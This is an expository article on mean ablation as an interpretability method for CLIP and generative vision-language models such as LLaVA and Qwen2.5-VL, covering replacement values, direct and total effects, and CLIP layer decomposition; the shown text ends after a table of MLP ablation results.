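# Mean ablation as a probe of vision-language model representations

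## The two kinds of model and the idea of ablation

Mean ablation is a method in interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher picks an internal part of a network, replaces its activation (the vector of numbers it produces for a given input) with the average of that activation over many inputs, and measures what the network can no longer do. Researchers have applied the method to two kinds of vision-language model. A contrastive model, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, encodes images and texts separately and scores how well they match. A generative vision-language model (generative VLM), such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL or InternVL, is a language model that receives an image as a sequence of vectors and writes text about it. Both kinds consist of transformers, and LLaVA contains CLIP's image encoder.

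### The residual stream

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. In a language model a token stands for a word or a piece of one; in an image encoder it stands for a patch of the picture. Every layer computes an update for each token and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term residual stream for the running sum that builds up in this way: at each token position, the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Writing $z_i^l$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$,

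$$z_i^l = z_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ comes from the attention part of the layer and $m_i^l$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network).

The MLP works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, independently of one another. Each head computes weights that determine how much each source position counts for the position being updated. Separately, it passes the vectors at those source positions through a linear map. The head's output is the weighted sum of the mapped vectors, and the outputs of all heads in the layer are added together.

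This additive structure is convenient for anyone who wants to take a network apart. If one term in the sum changes, the new sum follows by subtraction. It also has an awkward side, since whatever a component adds stays in the stream until some later component cancels it, and every later layer can draw on it in the meantime. (Real transformers also rescale the stream with a normalisation step, which most derivations, including the ones below, leave out to keep the algebra readable.)

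### One image in CLIP

The image encoder in ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the version of CLIP that appears most often in this literature, cuts a square image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds a position embedding that marks the patch's place in the grid. It then prepends the class token, a vector learned in training that starts out the same for every image.

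All 577 vectors pass through the layers together. Any position can attend to any other, so the class token accumulates information from the whole picture. After the last layer CLIP drops the patch vectors, keeps the class token, and multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$. The result is the image representation $M_{\text{image}}(I)$. A separate text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, $M_{\text{text}}(t)$, and the model's output is the cosine similarity of the two:

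$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, increasing the similarity of every image to its own text and decreasing its similarity to all the other texts in the batch. A representation only has to single out the right caption among the wrong ones, so nothing in the objective rewards a full description of the image.

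Zero-shot classification uses the same score. To label the dog photograph, one fills a template such as "A photo of a {label}." with each candidate class, encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose sentence scores highest. The template helps because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the construction machine. Radford's team reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. They point out that the procedure amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. ImageNet accuracy is therefore easy to measure before and after an ablation.

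### The same image in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 starts with the same encoder and keeps its weights frozen during training. CLIP uses only the projected class token, while LLaVA uses all 576 patch vectors (Li, Koh and Du, 2024, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*). LLaVA does not use CLIP's projection matrix $P$ or its text encoder.

The patch vectors next pass through an adapter, a small network that converts them to the width of the language model's word embeddings. The original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this. LLaVA-1.5, which the same group described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a two-layer MLP. The adapter outputs 576 visual tokens, which enter the language model (Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters) as if they were words. But Neo, Ong and colleagues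 report in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) that decoding these tokens through the model's vocabulary produces nothing meaningful, so the visual token over the dog's head does not translate to "dog".

The order of the input matters for later experiments. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Mini*, give it as system prompt first, then the visual tokens, then the user's question. The language model generates its answer one token at a time, each conditional on everything before it:

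$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $X_q$ is the question and $X_a$ is the answer. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes before the question, the vectors at the visual positions are the same whatever the user asks. The model can adapt its use of the image to the question only at the later text positions, where attention heads retrieve information from the visual tokens. It predicts each new word from the residual stream at the last position.

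Other generative VLMs have the same overall design but use different components. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, has its own vision transformer and no matching CLIP-style text encoder, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) points out. LLaVA models, by contrast, share their image-encoder weights with a contrastive model, which is a large part of why they are well suited to comparing the two kinds of model.

### Decoding a representation and intervening on it

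The older way to study a representation is the linear probe, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) traces to Alain and Bengio (2016). A researcher records a layer's activations for many labelled inputs, trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and tests the classifier on new inputs. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form that a linear map can recover. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information, because the classifier is not part of the network.

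On most of the datasets that Radford's team tried, for example, CLIP's zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained with labels on CLIP's own features. Poorly chosen class names may explain some of the gap, but the features clearly contain class information that the comparison with text does not extract.

Li and colleagues found a much starker case. They gave CLIP pairs of captions that differed only in "left of" and "right of" and measured how often it matched an image to the correct one. On one such set CLIP scored 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, scored 96.6%. The encoder therefore held spatial information that CLIP did not use. This information was apparently in the patch vectors, which CLIP discards. When they trained a LLaVA on the class token alone, its accuracy was 44.2%, against 84.5% for a comparable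 model with the patches, although a model's failure to learn something from the class token does not quite prove that the information is absent there.

Ablation goes after use. It is an intervention: run the network on an input and record the output, change one internal quantity, recompute the output with the change in place, and compare. The comparison might be in classification accuracy, in the score of a particular word, or in whether the word "dog" still turns up in the description. McGrath and colleagues write the intervention with the do-operator from the theory of causation,

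$$y\big(x \mid \text{do}(A = \tilde a)\big)$$

meaning the output on input $x$ when component $A$ has the value $\tilde a$, regardless of what the earlier layers would have given it. Everything that depends on $A$ then follows from $\tilde a$. Neural networks suit this kind of analysis unusually well. An epidemiologist has to guess at the causal graph and can rarely intervene, whereas a researcher with a network's weights knows the graph completely and can set any node in it to any value.

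If the output changes, it depended on that activation for that input and that replacement. If the output does not change, the result is harder to interpret because of how the output is recomputed.

### Direct and total effect

The total effect of changing a component is the difference in output when every later component recalculates on the altered input. The direct effect is the difference when all other components keep their values from the original run, so only the changed component's own contribution to the output changes.

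A toy network with three components, A, B and C, illustrates the difference. Each component produces one number, and the network outputs their sum, $y = a + b + c$. A and C both copy the input $u$, so $a = u$ and $c = u$. B takes A's output as its input, and the table gives three possibilities for what B computes from it. Suppose $u = 3$ and $a$ averages 1 over the reference dataset, so ablating A replaces $a = 3$ with 1.

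| What B computes | Output before ablation | Direct effect of ablating A | Total effect of ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 2a$ (builds on A) | 12 | −2 | −6 |
| $b = u - a$ (fills in for A) | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| $b = -a$ (cancels A) | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The direct effect is always −2, because A's own term falls from 3 to 1 and the other terms don't change. The total effect depends on B. When B builds on A, B's contribution also drops, from 6 to 2, so the total effect is −6, three times the direct effect. When B fills in for A, it contributes nothing in the intact network but 2 when A is ablated, so the output doesn't change. The last two rules come from a simpler model by McGrath and colleagues, who call this filling in self-repair and the cancelling rule erasure. They found signs of both in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

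The total effect is zero under both self-repair and erasure, but A's contribution reaches the output only under self-repair, where it supplies half of the intact network's answer. A researcher who measured only the total effect would call A unimportant in both cases. Measuring only the direct effect would miss the erasure and, when B builds on A, two thirds of the damage.

In CLIP, the direct effect is cheap to compute. The final class token is a running sum, and projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections, so

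$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P z_{0}^{0} + \sum_{l} P a_{0}^{l} + \sum_{l} P m_{0}^{l}$$

with position 0 for the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from this equation. They swap individual terms for their averages and score the new sum against the text vectors. No later layer runs again, and they state openly that they set aside the influence of one layer on another.

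The visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 have no direct effect on the next word, because a component can have one only if it writes to the last position, and the visual tokens sit at earlier positions. They can only influence the next word through at least one attention head. Replacing a visual token and checking the answer therefore always measures a total effect, which includes any amplification or repair by the language model. Accuracy drops in a direct-effect study of CLIP and a visual-token study of LLaVA measure different quantities, so comparing their sizes would be a mistake.

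### Mean ablation and where it came from

Mean ablation fixes the replacement value. For a component with activation $a(x)$ on input $x$, and a reference dataset $D$,

$$a(x) \;\longleftarrow\; \bar a = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} a(x')$$

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference dataset, so that the activation no longer varies with the input. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) explains the intuition that if the rest of the network can't access the true value, the mean is the most general estimate of it. Other possible replacements are zeros or the activation from another input, and the choice affects the result.

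The method came out of work on language models and toy networks in 2022 and 2023. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) credits it to Wang and colleagues, who worked out how the language model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name. Gandelsman and colleagues instead cite Nanda and colleagues' 2023 study of grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later and rather suddenly, learns the general rule. Gandelsman and colleagues brought the method to research on CLIP in 2023, and Neo and colleagues applied it to the visual tokens of LLaVA in 2024. It remains in use for language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it as a do-intervention that clamps each component to its mean, with a separate mean for every token position.

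## What the replacement value does

A transformer produces a separate activation at every token position, so 1,000 reference images give each component of CLIP's image encoder 577,000 vectors to average. There are several ways to group them. With $a_i(x)$ for the activation at position $i$ on input $x$, the general form of mean ablation is

$$a_i(x) \;\longleftarrow\; \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{(x',j)\in R_i} a_j(x')$$

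where $R_i$ is the set of input-position pairs that supply the replacement for position $i$. The choice of $R_i$ determines what the ablation removes.

### Which activations go into the mean

| Variant | What $R_i$ contains | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | Every position of every reference input | Image content and differences between positions | The component's average output |
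| Mean per position | Position $i$ of every reference input | Image content | A fixed profile over the positions |
| Mean per stream | All image positions, or all text positions | Content and position within the stream | The difference between image tokens and text tokens |
| Batch mean | The inputs that the model processes together with $x$ | Most of the image content | Whatever the batch has in common, and a share of $x$ itself |
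| Mean over a contrasting task | Inputs that pose a different task | What the component contributes to the original task | What it typically contributes to the other task |

Mean ablation can use a global mean or a per-position mean, and the two can give different results. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, use both on an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which scan the tokens in sequence. Three quantities that control the scan depend on the input. Averaging them over images and tokens removes all variation, while averaging over images alone keeps a fixed profile across token positions. One of the three, the step size, acts mostly as such a profile. A global mean would destroy that profile, and a researcher might mistake the damage for a loss of information about the image.

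Generative VLMs raise a further problem, because the number of visual tokens can depend on the size of the image. The tenth token of a small image then shows a different part of the scene from the tenth token of a large one, and a per-position mean makes little sense. Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, use a mean per stream instead:

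$$\mu_{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_s^{(n)}|}\sum_{t\in P_s^{(n)}} a^{(n)}(t)$$

Here $P_s^{(n)}$ is the set of image positions (or text positions) in example $n$. The inner sum averages within one example, so a large image with thousands of tokens counts no more than a small one. There is a separate $\mu_s$ for each layer and module, and every image position receives the same vector.

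The batch mean is convenient because it needs no separate pass over a reference dataset, but it is the least clean of the five. In a batch of eight, one eighth of the replacement is the original activation, and in a batch of one, a per-position mean changes nothing. The same image also gets a different replacement when it is batched with different images. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reserve the term "total ablation" for replacements that are statistically independent of the input, and a batch mean fails that condition. A mean over a reference dataset that includes the test images also fails it, though the dependence shrinks as the dataset grows. Kousar and Zia took 256 reference images from their evaluation set of 50,000. When they recomputed the results on 48,000 images outside every reference set, no effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points.

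Mean ablation can replace a component's output with its average output on a contrasting task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested this on a language model that learns "off-by-one addition" from examples in its prompt, so that 3 + 3 makes 7. It replaced the output of the relevant attention heads with their average output on 100 ordinary additions. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Zero ablation and copying the heads' output from a matching ordinary sum had the same result, so the choice of replacement value made no difference in this case.

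### What averaging does to a vector's length

One might expect an average activation to have about the same length, or norm, as the activations that went into it. It is shorter. Write $\mu$ for the mean and split each activation into the mean and a deviation, $x = \mu + (x-\mu)$. Then

$$E\|x\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + 2\,\mu\cdot E[x-\mu] + E\|x-\mu\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + E\|x-\mu\|^2$$

The middle term vanishes because the deviations average to zero. The last term is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The squared length of the mean is therefore less than the average squared length by the total variance. The two are equal only if the activation never varies, in which case mean ablation does nothing.

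The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5. Their mean, (3, 0), has length 3, and their total variance is 16, so the formula gives 25 = 9 + 16. Averaging zeroes the second coordinate, the only one in which the two inputs differ.

When all activations have the same length, the mean's length as a fraction of that length is the square root of the average cosine similarity between two independent draws. In the example, two draws are equally likely to match (cosine 1) or differ (cosine −0.28), so the average cosine is 0.36 and the mean is 0.6 times as long as a single activation. The mean is nearly full length for a component that writes almost the same vector for every image, and it gets shorter as the output depends more on the image.

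The effect of the shrinkage depends on where the researcher intervenes. If they replace the whole residual stream at some position, the next normalisation step rescales the short vector to a standard length, so only its direction remains wrong. If they replace a single component's output, the short vector is added to full-length terms and contributes less to the sum.

The other common replacements compare as follows on the same two vectors. The matched noise is drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the real activations in each coordinate.

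| Replacement | Value | Average squared length | Average squared distance from the true activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 25 |
| Mean | (3, 0) | 9 | 16 |
| Resample | (3, 4) or (3, −4) at random | 25 | 32 |
| Matched Gaussian noise | 3, and a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 4 | 25 | 32 |

If $V$ is the total variance, the distances in the last column are $\|\mu\|^2+V$ for zero, $V$ for the mean, and $2V$ for both resampling and matched noise. The mean is a good guess in the sense that no other constant is closer to the true activations on average. Resampling keeps the length realistic but typically moves the activation further than the mean does.

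### Whether later layers can handle the mean

The usual argument for using the mean is that it disrupts later layers less than zero does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later components "off-distribution", giving them inputs outside the range they received in training, whereas the mean adds the information common to the reference dataset and is much less likely to do so. In that paper's experiments, the researchers had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

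A mean can be close to the real activations on average and still resemble none of them. In the example, the mean, (3, 0), lies 4 units from both vectors. This is typical in high dimensions. If an activation has a thousand coordinates that vary roughly independently, its squared distance from the mean is a sum of a thousand terms and is close to $V$ for almost every input. The activations therefore form a shell around the mean, and almost none lie near it.

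Whether that does harm depends on what the network computes next. Suppose that a later layer computes the absolute value of the second coordinate, which it can do with two ordinary neurons:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_2) + \max(0, -x_2)$$

The function $f$ gives 4 on both (3, 4) and (3, −4), but 0 at their mean, (3, 0). The output at the average input therefore differs from the average output. The intact network never produces 0, and anything that relies on the usual 4 will malfunction. Mean ablation thus shows damage even though $f$ doesn't use the difference between the two inputs. Resample ablation would correctly show none, because either real vector gives 4.

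McGrath and colleagues explain that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation, repeated over many draws, averages the effects of the replacements. The two methods give the same result if everything downstream is linear. Adding terms to the residual stream is linear, but attention weights, MLPs and normalisation are not.

### Noise, resampling and the learned constant

Researchers first worked through these problems in language models, often with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to corrupt a prompt. The first adds strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the second replaces those words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". On factual recall questions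 in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak patching effect in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacement did.

Zhang and Nanda also found evidence, which they call tentative, that noise disrupts a mechanism inside the network as well as removing information. The smaller GPT-2 contains heads that complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by attending to the right name and copying it. On normal prompts, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserved this pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Noise split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 going to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda extend the warning to any intervention that gives a layer unfamiliar inputs, including ablation.

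Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, because a zero activation has no special meaning. They generally recommend copying activations from a prompt that differs in one chosen respect.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later components needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The model may then process the input as if it were a different one, or the replacement may contradict the other components so badly that later activations become incoherent. The absolute-value example involves only spoofing. Resampling also risks spoofing, because an activation from a photograph of a cat is evidence that a cat is present.

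A researcher who wants to know whether the model needs a component is after the deletion effect alone. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least damage,

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; E_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(A=a)),\; M(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. They call this optimal ablation. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, and the proof is short. A random replacement is a lottery over constants, and the average loss of a lottery cannot be lower than the loss of its best ticket. In the absolute-value example $a^*$ could be either real vector, with no loss at all.

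There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers find it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the task mean and trains for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out data has not improved for 150 steps.

On the name-completion task in GPT-2, the loss under optimal ablation for the median attention head or MLP was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. All of these methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the entire excess over optimal ablation to spoofing. On that reading, about two thirds of the damage measured under mean ablation for a typical component comes from the value of the mean. However, the gradient descent used in optimal ablation can choose vectors that the component could not produce, so the result shows how well the model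 could do without the information, which may differ from how it behaves when the information is merely missing.

The mean $\bar a$ is the optimal constant when everything after the component is a linear map $W$ and the loss is the squared error, because it minimises $E\|W(a-A(x))\|^2$ over $a$. Direct-effect studies of CLIP come close to meeting these conditions, but interventions on the visual tokens of a generative VLM do not, since the whole language model lies downstream.

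The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2's heads on the name-completion task under four replacements. The ranking from single-head ablation scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with matched Gaussian noise and 0.753 with the mean. Li and Janson compared rankings with the damage from swapping in activations from a prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

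### Two tests in image encoders

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested the claim that a mean stays in distribution on image encoders of the DINO family, which learn from pictures without captions. Some of these encoders have registers, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The researchers replaced the registers after every layer and then trained simple linear classifiers on the encoder's output, one to recognise the object and one to label each patch. The results for DINOv3 were:

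| Registers | Object recognition (%) | Patch labelling (%) | Cosine similarity of patch vectors to the intact run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.0 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 25.4 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| Mean | 62.1 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| Matched Gaussian noise | 62.0 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| Registers of another image | 62.0 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

The three replacements other than zeros remove the same image-specific content but barely reduce performance. Testing only zeros would have suggested that the registers hold something indispensable. The agreement among the other three is better evidence than the mean alone, because they differ in length and in how far they move the activation. Parodi and colleagues could also decode the object's class from individual registers, so the registers hold class information that the encoder does not need for these tasks.

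The mean is a good replacement in this case. The patch vectors stay at a similarity of 0.999, which suggests that the registers barely differ between images in ways that affect the patches, and the average of nearly identical vectors is close to a real one. Replacing the class token with its mean, however, reduced object recognition to 0.1%, the same as replacing it with zeros. Any constant would give this result, because a classifier that receives the same vector for every image picks the same class every time, and with 1,000 classes it is right 0.1% of the time.

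Kousar and Zia asked whether mean ablation does damage because it removes content or only because it perturbs the residual stream. Replacing $x$ with $\bar x$ adds the perturbation $\bar x - x$. For comparison, they added the same perturbation at the same place with its coordinates shuffled, which preserves its length but makes it unrelated to what the block computed. If the shuffled perturbation does as much damage as the real one, the damage is weak evidence that the lost content mattered.

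In the smallest MambaVision model, shuffled ablation hurt accuracy almost exactly as much as real mean ablation. Mean ablation of a single block lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the difference between real and shuffled damage lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, real ablation was worse than shuffled ablation by up to 4.2 points. This is mildly encouraging for mean ablation in CLIP, because DeiT-Small is a plain vision transformer and therefore closer to CLIP's encoder, but Kousar and Zia did not test CLIP. Part of the contrast between the two models also comes from how little any single MambaVision block matters, since an effect of 0.34 points leaves hardly any room for real and shuffled ablation to differ.

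### Replacement values in Qwen2.5-VL

Chowdhury and colleagues directly compared replacement values in a generative VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In each layer of the language model, linear maps called projections produce the vectors that attention and the MLP use. They overwrote the outputs of these projections at all image positions, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on three benchmarks. WhatsUp tests spatial relations, POPE tests whether the model can tell if a given object is in the picture, and ScienceQA contains school science questions with an image.

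Four replacements were tested: the image-stream mean, zeros, Gaussian noise, and a real visual-token activation drawn at random from a stored collection. The mean preserved accuracy most consistently across the early layers. Zeros and noise caused larger immediate drops, especially on ScienceQA. The random real activation preserved accuracy about as well as the mean in some layers, but its results were less stable and depended on which activation was drawn.

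The real activation is more in distribution than the mean because it has a realistic length, which the mean lacks, and came from a previous run of the model. But it also carries the content of one patch from one picture, and that content then appears at every image position. Spoofing would explain the instability of the real activation better than its length would.

The paper plots the four accuracy curves but doesn't tabulate them, and each point is based on 100 questions. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, although using the same questions for all four replacements makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The noise condition is also hard to interpret because the paper gives a scale for each coordinate but no mean, and noise centered on zero would remove the component's average output as well as its content. The experiment provides stronger evidence for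 using the mean instead of zeros than for using it instead of a real activation.

The intervention overwrites what a layer computes at the image positions, but the residual stream there still carries the incoming visual tokens. An unablated later layer can still use them, so the intervention does not show that the early layers can work without the image.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, found no such consistent order in the same model. They used linear probes to pick out heads associated with eight functions, such as mathematical reasoning or recalling facts, and then changed the output of those heads in one of three ways. They scaled it by a small factor such as 0.001 (in effect a zero ablation), replaced it with an activation from a question about a different function, or replaced it with the mean over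 all questions about another function. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct after each intervention, for five of the eight functions.

| Function of the ablated heads | Near zero | Activation from another function | Mean over another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision (colour, shape, size) | 6.45 | 0.00 | 3.80 |
| High-level vision (objects, scenes) | 16.67 | 20.45 | 17.39 |
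| Recalling facts | 57.14 | 12.86 | 10.00 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 2.43 | 17.07 | 37.17 |
| Inference | 0.00 | 14.32 | 3.80 |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the same paper elsewhere gives a different score, 12.9, for the near-zero intervention on low-level vision. The large differences go in opposite directions for fact recall and mathematics. With the fact-recall heads near zero, the model still answered more than half of the questions, but with the average activity from another function in their place, it answered only a tenth. For mathematics, the near-zero intervention did much more harm. A mean over a contrasting task is therefore not generally milder than zero, because it supplies content that can do more or less harm than near-zero activity, depending on the task.

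*Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) uses several replacements because each controls for something different. It studies models, including versions of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, that generate extra continuous vectors as a kind of visual scratch pad before they answer. Zeros remove the content of these vectors but keep their place in the sequence. Matched noise also keeps their scale. Copying the first vector into every position preserves the number of vectors but removes the differences between them. In many configurations, zeros and matched noise reduced accuracy little or not at all. This negative result is fairly strong because even the replacement most likely to exaggerate a component's importance had almost no effect.

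### The choice of reference dataset

Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference dataset and keeps what is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points this out for both mean and resample ablation. The inputs in the dataset therefore determine what the experiment tests.

Suppose that a component of CLIP's encoder responds to dogs, and that the test image is the photograph of a dog. If the reference dataset covers all of ImageNet, the mean contains only a faint trace of "dog", and ablation removes most of the component's contribution. If it consists of dog photographs, the mean still says "dog" at nearly full strength. Accuracy in telling dogs from cats may then hardly change, although the component is important for exactly that. The total variance splits into a part between classes and a part within them,

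$$V = V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}$$

and a mean over a single class removes only the variation within that class. Whatever constant remains adds a fixed offset to CLIP's score for each class. For a photograph of a cat, the same dog mean would be active misinformation.

The name-completion task shows the same dependence in a language model. Every prompt calls for a name as the next word, so a mean over these prompts preserves the information that a name should follow but removes which name it is. A mean over general web text removes both, as zeros do. An attention head that only establishes that a name should follow will therefore look irrelevant when replaced with the task mean, but essential when replaced with the web-text mean.

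Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the replacement value determines what an ablation detects. Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Using activations from an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that represent the language. A plain ablation affects components that carry either kind of information, so it does not distinguish between them. For the same reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes its means over altered versions of the task's inputs, which share the format of the originals.

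The size of the reference dataset matters much less. The mean of $N$ independent activations has an expected squared error of $V/N$, where $V$ is the total variance, so with 100 activations the error is 1% of the variance. Parodi and colleagues varied their dataset between 100 and 5,000 images, and accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Chowdhury and colleagues tried between 1 and 500 examples for Qwen2.5-VL. They settled on 100 because the same layers were sensitive at every size and larger sets gave no consistent improvement. Adding images makes the estimate of the mean more precise, but it does not correct for the wrong mix of images.

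## Which layers write CLIP's image representation

CLIP represents each image as a single vector, which it compares with text vectors. Every layer of the image encoder adds to the image vector. Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to find which of these additions zero-shot classification depends on.

### Unrolling the residual stream

At the class token's position, each layer adds its attention output $a_0^l$ and its MLP output $m_0^l$ to the residual stream. The final residual stream at that position is therefore the sum of the input class token $z_0^0$ and the outputs of every layer. Multiplying this sum by the projection matrix $P$ gives one input term, $P z_0^0$, and two terms for each layer, $P a_0^l$ and $P m_0^l$.

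ViT-L-14 has 24 layers, which give 49 terms. Each term is a vector in the space that images and texts share, so its inner product with the vector for "A photo of a dog." is its contribution to the dog score.

The term $P z_0^0$ is the same for every image because the input class token is a learned constant. Its mean therefore equals its value, so mean ablation does not change it.

The sum of these terms is exact, but it shows only the layer at which each contribution entered the class token. Layer 20 computes $a_0^{20}$ from what layers 1 to 19 wrote, yet all of $a_0^{20}$ counts as layer 20's contribution.

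### Folding in layer normalisation

CLIP normalises the final class token before projecting it. For a vector $x$, layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each coordinate. Rearranged, this is

$$\text{LN}(x) = s \odot x - b, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta$$

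where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The difficulty is that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the whole sum, so one can't normalise the terms separately and then add them up.

Gandelsman and colleagues take $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the intact run and hold them fixed for that image, which leaves a linear map and a shift. They fold $s$ into $P$ and divide the shift among the terms $x_k$ of the sum:

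$$c_k(I) = P(s \odot x_k) - w_k P b, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

They give equal shares to all the pieces of the attention output, though any other division would also add up to the right total.

Ablation changes the sum's mean and standard deviation, which rerunning the last step would recompute. Holding them fixed probably makes little difference, because a new $\sigma$ would mostly rescale the vector (except for the $\beta$ term), and cosine similarity does not depend on length. The encoder also normalises the input of every attention layer and MLP, but this does not affect the decomposition, which contains only those layers' outputs.

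### What the swap does to the class scores

Replacing a set $S$ of terms with their means gives a new image representation by subtraction:

$$\tilde M(I) = M_{\text{image}}(I) - \sum_{k \in S} \big(c_k(I) - \bar c_k\big)$$

One pass over the images records all the terms, and any combination of ablations then requires only additions. For a class with text $t$, ablating term $k$ lowers the score by $\langle c_k(I) - \bar c_k,\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$, before the division by the vectors' lengths. A term therefore affects classification only if it varies between images in directions that separate the classes' text vectors.

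A small example shows how this differs from finding the largest term. Suppose the first coordinate is the dog score, the second is the cat score, and the reference dataset is these two photographs.

| Photograph | Attention | MLPs | Intact sum | MLPs at their mean | Attention at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (5, 4) | (8, 5): dog | (8, 5): dog | (7, 6): dog |
| Cat | (1, 3) | (5, 4) | (6, 7): cat | (6, 7): cat | (7, 6): dog |

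The MLPs contribute most of both scores, but they contribute the same amount for both images, so replacing their output with its mean changes nothing. Replacing the attention output with its mean gives both images the same vector and therefore the same label.

### MLPs and attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues ran the experiment on three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, trained on the LAION-2B collection of image-text pairs. They computed the means over the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and measured accuracy on the same images. With that many images, each one has a negligible effect on the means.

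Replacing the direct effects of all MLPs at once reduced accuracy as follows.

| Model | Intact (%) | All MLPs ablated (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 1.65 |

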